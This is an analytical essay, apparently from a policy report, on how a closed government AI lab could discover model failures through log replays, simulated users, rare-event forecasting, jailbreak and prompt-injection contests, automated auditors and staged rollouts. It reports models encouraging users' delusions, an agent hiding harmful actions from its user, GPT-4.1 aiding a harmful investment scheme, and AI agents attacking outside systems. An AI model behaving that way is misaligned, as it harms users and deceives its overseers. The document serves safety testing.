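Williams and colleagues found that a single model's failure rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions, but the researchers suspect that sampling only the latest conversations would have worked better. They also warn that they studied a series of fairly similar models, so their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden jump in capability, such as a government lab would make if it moved quickly ahead of the companies.

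Even with newer logs, a replay is also limited because the earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's replies, and the user was reacting to those. If the old model gently discouraged a user's delusion in its first answer and the user dropped the subject, the replay won't show that a new model would have encouraged the delusion.

This might be one reason OpenAI underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. It predicted about 11 cases per 100,000 replies and found 32. But differences between the simulation and the live product could also be a cause. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one.

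### Buying or compelling access to companies' logs

A government lab could get much better material by buying recent logs from AI companies or ordering the companies to hand them over. In OpenAI's experiments, replaying a few hundred thousand conversations, a tiny part of what ChatGPT handles in a day, couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Privacy is the obstacle to replaying recorded conversations. OpenAI replays only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats and business customers, removes identifying details automatically and publishes only totals. Sheahan and Carroll write that companies usually can't share private conversations even with academics and safety organisations. People who agree to help OpenAI improve ChatGPT are not also agreeing to give a government their questions about an abortion,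 a tax problem or an expired visa.

Removing names would only partly protect users' privacy. A person who mentions their job, their town and an unusual illness is often easy to identify, and a government has other records to compare with the transcript. Other agencies would soon want to search the collection for their own purposes. If the lab were secret, nobody outside could check that it used the conversations only for replays.

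It could also make the data less useful, because many people would stop confiding in chatbots once they learned that a government lab might read their conversations. The lab can't get such private conversations from its own staff.

The lab could reduce the intrusion by installing its model on guarded computers inside a company, running the replays there and taking away only the totals. But then a secret model would be on the company's premises, and some of its staff would probably need clearances.

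A better option might be to copy WildChat. The lab could pay for adults to use an ordinary commercial chatbot if they agree to let the lab keep and replay what they type. The lab would get new conversations every month, with real consent, and no volunteer would use the secret model. It would still collect too little from children, people in crisis and people who distrust the government.

### Simulated users

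A lab could avoid the privacy problem by having a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) lists low cost and less dependence on sensitive data among the advantages of this approach. A simulated user can also respond to the new model's replies, which a recorded user can't.

Simulated users are too nice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI customer service agent, across 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

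The transcripts suggest why. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns, but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15%. A simulated customer tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. Simulated customers also rarely became angry when the agent made a mistake. The human participants were paid to play customers, so real customers might be even more difficult.

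*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ordinary chatbot conversations. The study took 1,000 real conversations, mostly about work, health, writing and technology, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 659 words when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a detailed character to play. The simulated users also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves.

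Many failures begin with a vague or careless request. The ChatGPT user who lost data to an Excel macro had asked for it in words that could be read two ways. A simulated user would probably have specified which cells to delete, so the macro would have worked and the failure would not have appeared in testing.

Better models don't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to people. The best reached 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7, and stronger models often did no better than weaker ones. When the researchers told one simulator to avoid the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. An AI judge isn't a safe check on realism either. The judge in *ToolTurns* (2026) rated conversations with simulated users above the reference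 dialogues, partly because the simulated conversations were longer.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for real users when developers evaluate AI assistants. This conflicts less with the less favourable results than it seems to, because a developer can still use simulated users to compare two assistants if they are too polite to both. But a closed lab can't rely on such users to estimate how often its model will fail or to discover new kinds of failure.

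Simulated users are probably most useful to a closed lab for exploring a danger it already has in mind. For example, once someone has thought of the risk that a teenager becomes more and more dependent on the model, the lab could run thousands of conversations with a simulated teenager, then check a sample against real people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

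Any replay is likely to miss failures that are rare relative to its size. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. By the rule of three, the lab would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

The lab may be able to learn something about such a failure without seeing it. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that usually gets a safe reply might get a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a dangerous reply the message's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by generating many replies to the message, or calculate the chance of one particular reply directly from the model.

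Most messages have an elicitation probability close to zero, and a few have a much higher one. As a lab tries more messages, the highest probability it has found keeps rising, and Jones and colleagues noticed that the rise follows a regular pattern. In the table's invented example, a lab measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Messages tried | Chance that the worst message gets a dangerous reply |
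|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The first two chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

In the paper's notation, a message with elicitation probability p gets the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p does. If ψ is the score that only one message in n exceeds, then for large n

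log(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, and it follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of messages they expect in real use.

They tested the method on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error equivalent to a factor of about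 250 and was too optimistic in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

Even when a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a lab can sometimes use it to tell whether a failure is likely to happen once a century or once a day, which it can't learn from a test that finds no failures. Jones and colleagues also had some success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model may act differently when it has real choices.

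The largest jump they tried was about a thousandfold, the same as the difference between the closed lab and the public product in the worked example. They never tested the method anywhere near a billion uses, because checking the forecast would have been too expensive. They also assumed that the messages in the test and in later use come from the same mixture. A closed lab that extrapolated from its staff's messages would therefore be forecasting what a billion uses by its own staff would produce, not a billion uses by the public.

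The method also cannot find a failure that nobody has thought of, because the lab has to define the behaviour before it can calculate anything. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which may give a lab more precise measurements to use in forecasts like these.

How much this helps depends on why a failure is rare. Suppose a model has a one in 10 million chance of giving a lethal answer to any of many ordinary medical questions. A lab with a million recorded questions could generate 30 replies to each and would probably see a lethal answer. Now suppose the model always gives the lethal answer to one particular question, but only one person in 10 million ever asks it. Generating 30 replies to each recorded question would then be no better than generating one, because the dangerous question probably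 isn't among them.

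## Recruiting people and AI systems to search for failures

If no recorded conversation contains a dangerous question, somebody has to think of it. A lab can pay people to do this, or run AI systems that try thousands of ideas. Both methods should raise r, because the searchers know what they are looking for and have a reason to report it. Both also raise p, because the searchers choose inputs more likely than ordinary ones to make the model fail.

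### Contests against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic guards some of its models with filters that block questions and answers on subjects such as chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests in which people tried to get past such filters with a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single approach that would get detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list.

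For the first contest, Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused many harmless requests, so it may not have been practical to use.

Anthropic then improved the filters and let anyone attack them for a week in February 2025. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past at least one of the eight questions, and those 339 spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

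The public and the invited testers attacked different filters with different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, and luck alone could explain why only the public succeeded. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, a group that searches for 3,000 hours will find none about 44% of the time.

The open contest showed how hard it is to know in advance whom to invite. If a lab had picked 100 of the 339 at random, it would have had a 75% chance of including at least one of the four winners, but only a 29% chance of including the one with the universal jailbreak. If it had picked 100 from everyone who tried, the chance of including that participant would have been below 1%. So a secret lab might do well to hold an open contest on a public model, then invite the people who do best to test its own model.

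Anthropic has since replaced these filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new version, and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, Anthropic can be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 570 hours on average. That is a much lower bar than the 3,700 hours it took to find one in the older version, so the lack of a universal jailbreak doesn't by itself show that the new filters are stronger. (Anthropic has other evidence that they are, such as a lower rate of successful attacks.)

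OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* is closer to what a secret lab would need. In April 2026, OpenAI offered vetted testers $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions its biological safeguards should block. A non-disclosure agreement covers all the testers' prompts, the model's responses and the testers' findings. OpenAI later doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6 to the programme. A secret lab could run the same programme with cleared testers.

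Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media and public forums, and it wants its standing bounty to be the one legitimate place to report them. A closed government lab couldn't copy this part of the programme, because nobody posts jailbreaks for a model that only a secret lab's staff can use.

### Contests on AI agents

In a larger contest, run by the security company Gray Swan and AISI for a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers got each kind of forbidden behaviour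 from all of them.

Several of the models were still unreleased, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. A secret lab could in principle enter its own model under a false name. But thousands of strangers would see what the model could do, and some of them might work for foreign intelligence services. That risk seems acceptable only if the model is no more capable than the best public ones.

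A later contest also tested whether participants could hide a failure from the user. They planted instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

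In ordinary use, r would be close to zero for such a failure, because the user sees a normal reply and has no reason to complain. In the contest, attackers knew what the agent was supposed to do, and in most scenarios software checked whether the agent had done it. Attackers could also read the conversation before writing their attack, which is unrealistic, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often real attacks work.

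Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. At IBM, each repair made the next failure harder to find, but nobody was repairing the models during the contest, and participants could reuse a good idea many times. So we can't infer from the steady rise how many distinct weaknesses the models had.

A few people had a disproportionate effect. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on several models and scenarios with only small changes in wording, and sorted them into five families. A single person wrote all the attacks in each of the first four families, and nine people contributed to the fifth. A small cleared team could therefore be very productive if it included the right people.

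A secret lab could also learn from attacks that work on other developers' models, especially well-defended ones. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A lab with a well-defended model would learn little from attacks on weakly defended ones, but it should take seriously any attack that works on the best-defended public model.

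An American or British government lab might not need to run a contest to get these attacks. Gray Swan gave the full set to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, while each company received only the attacks against its own model and against models that anyone can download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026, so new attacks should keep coming as long as companies keep entering public models.

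### Hackers and clinicians at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has been paying outsiders to find security flaws in its systems since 2016. Its *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) says that 1,410 people signed up for the first programme, which covered five public websites and lasted less than four weeks. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The department received 1,189 reports in total, 138 of which described real, distinct flaws.

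Earlier professional tests had missed all 138 vulnerabilities that the hackers found, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account by USDS, the government's own technology service. The programme cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The Department of Defense estimated that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million.

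Almost nine reports in ten were duplicates or didn't describe a valid flaw. The department hired HackerOne to sort them and kept a team ready to fix flaws as they were reported. An AI lab would probably find the sorting harder, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is sycophantic, whereas a tester can usually demonstrate that a website has a security flaw.

The websites were public, so this was an easy case for a secretive organisation. But the department also had a separate contract, dating from 2016 as well, for testing sensitive internal systems (FedTech, 2018). In *Pentagon awards contracts to unleash more white-hat hackers on DOD's 'high-value assets'*, Doubleday (2018) reports that the department hired three companies to expand this work, with tests that could run all year. The head of one of them, Synack, told eWEEK that it had already run crowdsourced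 programmes on sensitive systems for the Air Force and the Army. He was selling the service, and he didn't say how many flaws were found. Still, a military organisation was willing to let selected outsiders attack systems that it didn't show the public.

The department has also tried this with language models. It recruited more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system (DefenseScoop, 2025), to test two possible uses: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025).

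That is about four problems per participant, but they are only "potential" problems. If the same share were real as in Hack the Pentagon, there would be around 90 real ones, which would still be a good result from 200 people. For medical errors, r should be much higher among clinicians than among patients, because a clinician can notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy, which a patient would probably miss.

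A closed lab could copy this exercise more easily than any public contest, because a government already employs doctors, tax inspectors, engineers and translators. But the organisers choose which uses to test, so they can miss unexpected ones. For example, a clinician checking summaries won't discover that soldiers have started asking the medical chatbot for marriage advice.

### A way for outsiders to report a flaw

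People sometimes find flaws without being hired to look for them. Before 2016 they had no way to report these flaws to the Pentagon, and a Pentagon official quoted by MeriTalk said that "many vulnerabilities went unreported" as a result. Someone who had broken into a military website also had good reason to fear prosecution. After its first contest, the department therefore adopted a policy that lets people report flaws without that fear.

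Outsiders can't probe a secret lab's model, but the lab's AI agents might attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The victim wouldn't know whom to tell. A government could set up one public office to take reports of suspected attacks by AI agents and pass them to the lab without confirming that the lab exists. The office would need staff at all hours so that warnings don't sit unread, as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion did.

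The lab's invited testers would need a different kind of protection, because permission to attack a model doesn't normally include permission to discuss the results, and discussing a secret model's results could be a crime. Testers would need to know which cleared person outside the lab could legally hear about a serious finding if managers ignored it, so that the lab wouldn't control both the search and its findings.

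### Ten thousand outside researchers

Kokotajlo's proposal to give ten thousand outside researchers access to the model would bring in far more experts than a bounty would. They would send requests to the model over a network, so they would never hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He calls this a compromise between publishing everything and keeping everything internal.

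Kokotajlo says in his essay for the AI Futures Project that he used to oppose this much openness because he feared it would intensify the race to build AGI. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and he suspects that a project's leaders would exaggerate the downsides of openness because they have their own reasons to prefer secrecy.

The number of researchers still matters for secrecy, because the formula for the chance of at least one report also gives the chance of at least one leak. If each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in a year, which is a guess, ten thousand of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak, while 300 have a 3% chance. The damage depends on what leaks. A rival would learn less from finding out that the model can design a new weapon than from finding out how the lab trained it, and researchers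 who only send requests would mostly know what the model can do.

Even at $10,000 each, clearances for ten thousand researchers would cost $100 million, a thousandth of a year's spending on a programme the size of the Manhattan Project. Delay would be a bigger obstacle than cost, since a model might be obsolete by the time its critics had clearance. Requiring clearance would also change who the critics were, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens and some of the most skeptical wouldn't accept a government's control over what they publish. The researchers who did get clearance could be unusually comfortable with secrecy.

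A smaller group might recover much of the benefit. Results from the contests suggest that a few exceptional people find a large share of the widely useful attacks, so 300 well-chosen researchers could be as useful as several thousand average ones. The lab could pick some of them by their results on public models and let an independent scientific body pick the rest, so that it didn't choose all its own critics. This would work best for jailbreaks, where results are easy to compare. It is harder to tell who would notice that a model is concealing something, because nobody has run a contest with a known answer on a model of that kind.

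More critics wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions, since the same leaders would still make them. Kokotajlo hopes the leaders would at least hear from a wider range of people first.

### AI systems that test other AI systems

An automated auditor is a language model that invents situations and tests another model in them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic used in summer 2025, when it and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic's Petri is another such tool.

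Anthropic's auditor worked roughly like this:

1. A short instruction sets out what to test. One told the auditor to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm and see how the model reacted to news that it would get new instructions the next day. Anthropic used 250 of these.
2. The auditor makes up the details, such as the company's files and the customers' names. It then talks to the model as the user, and invents the results when the model uses a tool.
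3. The conversation continues for 32 turns, or 80 in some cases.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for sycophancy, help with crime and other bad behaviour.
5. Researchers read the judge's summaries and some of the transcripts.

The auditor found failures that build up during a conversation, which replays of single replies tend to miss. When it played someone with delusions, the models usually disagreed at first and suggested getting help. If the simulated user ignored this, the models began to encourage the delusions after a few turns. Every model from both companies did this at least sometimes. A closed lab could have found the same failure without involving anyone who was ill.

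But somebody has to think of testing for delusions. By the time of the exercise, OpenAI's leaders had received the strange emails from users, and the sycophantic update had been in the news. Bowman and colleagues call their set of instructions "fairly arbitrary", and it's hard to know what they would have included if the public had never used a chatbot.

Anthropic also ran a second auditor 50 times on each model, for about half an hour each time. This auditor had no list of situations. Anthropic told it only to look for concerning behaviour and let it choose its own approach. Even with this freedom, it mostly tried to get dangerous information by claiming that it was for education or fiction, which people had been doing to chatbots for years. An auditor built on a newer model might be more inventive.

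In complicated situations, the auditor often failed to set up tests for strategic deception or self-preservation as the researchers intended, and the judge lost track of the consequences of the model's actions. Anthropic therefore published no scores for those behaviours, which are among those a closed lab would most want to measure. The test software also almost certainly caused some failures, because Anthropic had built it for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made obvious mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations.

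An auditor can also accidentally reveal that a scenario is a test. In one test, the model managed a city's water supply during a drought, and the auditor wanted to see whether it would expose unfair treatment of the poor. While the model was looking through files, the auditor added a list of journalists' email addresses, and the model wrote to them. Such a convenient list makes the behaviour more likely, and a capable model may also recognise from it that the situation isn't real.

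An auditor sometimes finds a failure it wasn't looking for. The wealth management test didn't go as planned and revealed little about how the model reacted to new instructions. But GPT-4.1 readily helped the simulated partner move a retired widow's savings into risky investments with high fees. A lab would miss such failures if it looked only at the score for the behaviour it had meant to test.

Bowman and colleagues write that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for tests, and that exchanging models gives each company the benefit of the other's ideas. They prefer publishing tests to arranging more exchanges, which take a lot of work. A secret lab couldn't send its model to a competitor, but it could bring in other developers' tests and run them itself.

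They also took the fact that the models they tested had been in public use for some time as some evidence against further major surprises. A secret lab would lack this evidence, so the same audit results would justify less confidence in a model that the public had never used.

### Panels of ordinary people

A lab could recruit a panel of people to use its chatbot for their own purposes for months, as they would use any other chatbot, to find out what they do with it when nobody gives them a task. This is different from red-teaming, even when the red team is diverse. After a public red-teaming contest at a hacker convention in 2023, the White House (2023) wrote that AI systems need continuous testing by people with different backgrounds and expertise, but the participants in that contest had come to make the models fail.

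If a lab paid 5,000 adults $20 a week each to have 20 conversations a week, the panel would cost $5.2 million a year and produce 100,000 conversations a week. At the rate Anthropic's researchers found for Claude, about 77 of these would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If the members resembled ChatGPT's users, three or four of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A failure that happens once in a million uses would occur only about five times a year. The panel would therefore be very good at exposing the harms of private conversation but poor at finding rare faults.

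The group's r could be high because members would agree in advance to let reviewers read whole conversations. The lab could also interview members a month later to learn whether they had followed the model's advice and regretted it, which a company can't easily do with its users.

Members' consent would be real, but knowing that researchers are reading would change what they say. They may not mention an affair or a debt, for example. The lab could reduce this by using software for the first reading and letting members delete conversations, but it would then lose some of the most revealing ones. The lab would also owe distressed members help from a clinician, because it would be wrong to let a delusion develop for six months to see how it ends. This help would interrupt some of the slow harms the lab had set out to study.

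A panel would also struggle to reproduce the way people learn from one another. On the internet, a new use for a chatbot or a new jailbreak can spread to thousands of people within days. Discoveries can't spread this way among five thousand strangers who have all agreed to keep their work secret. Recruiting whole families, workplaces or groups of friends would help, since their members could at least talk among themselves.

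The difficulty is that every member would see a secret model's answers. But most private conversations don't require its most dangerous abilities, so the lab could block questions about weapons and hacking. It could also avoid saying how capable the model is and keep the model on the lab's own computers. Members might still guess that they were using something unusual. If the lab found that unacceptable, it could give them a weaker model trained in the same way, though some failures would differ from the secret model's.

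### Opening the model to officials in stages

Officials are the easiest large group for a government lab to reach. The lab could start with its own staff, add one department and then open the model to the whole government, fixing the failures it finds at each stage. The table shows how long each stage would need to last for the lab to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one failure report, if each person used the model 20 times a week and one in ten failures was reported.

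| People with access | Failure in 1 of 100,000 uses | Failure in 1 of a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 weeks | almost 3 years |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 15 weeks |
| 2 million | half a day | 5 days |

The first stage is too small to find very rare failures in a reasonable time. It is meant to catch common failures before they affect more people. Closer inspection would shorten this stage. If half of all failures reached the lab, it would take three weeks instead of 15.

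When adding another department, a lab would learn more from one whose work is different from that of the departments already using the model than from the largest one. Officials who deal with the public are especially useful because their questions would show the lab some of the public's problems without giving the public access. A clerk in a benefits office might ask the model about a widow who can't find her husband's papers, and a consular officer might ask about a tourist in a foreign jail. But the lab would see these problems in an official's tidy wording, so the questions would help more with finding false statements about unusual situations than with finding faults in how the model talks to someone in distress.

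Each stage would also add people who could leak, and millions of officials couldn't keep a model's existence secret. A lab that wanted to stay completely secret would have to stop after the first stage or two. If it only wanted to protect the weights and the most dangerous abilities, it could add many more people.

### Which searchers find which failures

Searchers are most productive when the lab can describe a failure in advance. It can then list forbidden questions, pay searchers for each one they get the system to answer, and check the answers with software. For these failures, a few hundred skilled people and an automated auditor could probably do better than millions of casual users. But the lab can't offer a prize for a failure nobody has imagined, so it would also need people who use the system without looking for failures.

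| Substitute | Failures it suits | Failures it would probably miss | Use in a secret lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted jailbreakers | Ways round known safeguards | Anything outside the rules of the contest | Easy, with clearances |
| Public contests | Ideas from talented people whom the lab wouldn't have invited | Weaknesses peculiar to the secret model | Only on other developers' models |
| Doctors and other specialists | False statements in their own field | Uses that the organisers didn't plan | Easy, since governments employ many |
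| Outside researchers | Weak safety arguments, and perhaps signs of concealment | Everyday harms that don't interest them | Hundreds seem feasible, ten thousand much less so |
| Automated auditors | Known dangers across thousands of long conversations | Complicated deception, and dangers missing from their instructions | Easy |
| Panels of ordinary adults | Harm in private life, and some new uses | Rare faults, and harm to children | Possible with a restricted model |
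| Officials in stages | Faults in office work, and some of the public's unusual problems | Most private conversations and deliberate misuse | Possible until the numbers threaten secrecy |

The panel and the officials would be the hardest part of the search to justify in a budget, because a bounty produces a count of jailbreaks, while a panel might go months without finding anything surprising. The lab would be paying for the chance to notice a change in how people use the system, like the one OpenAI underestimated when ordinary users began asking ChatGPT for advice about their lives.
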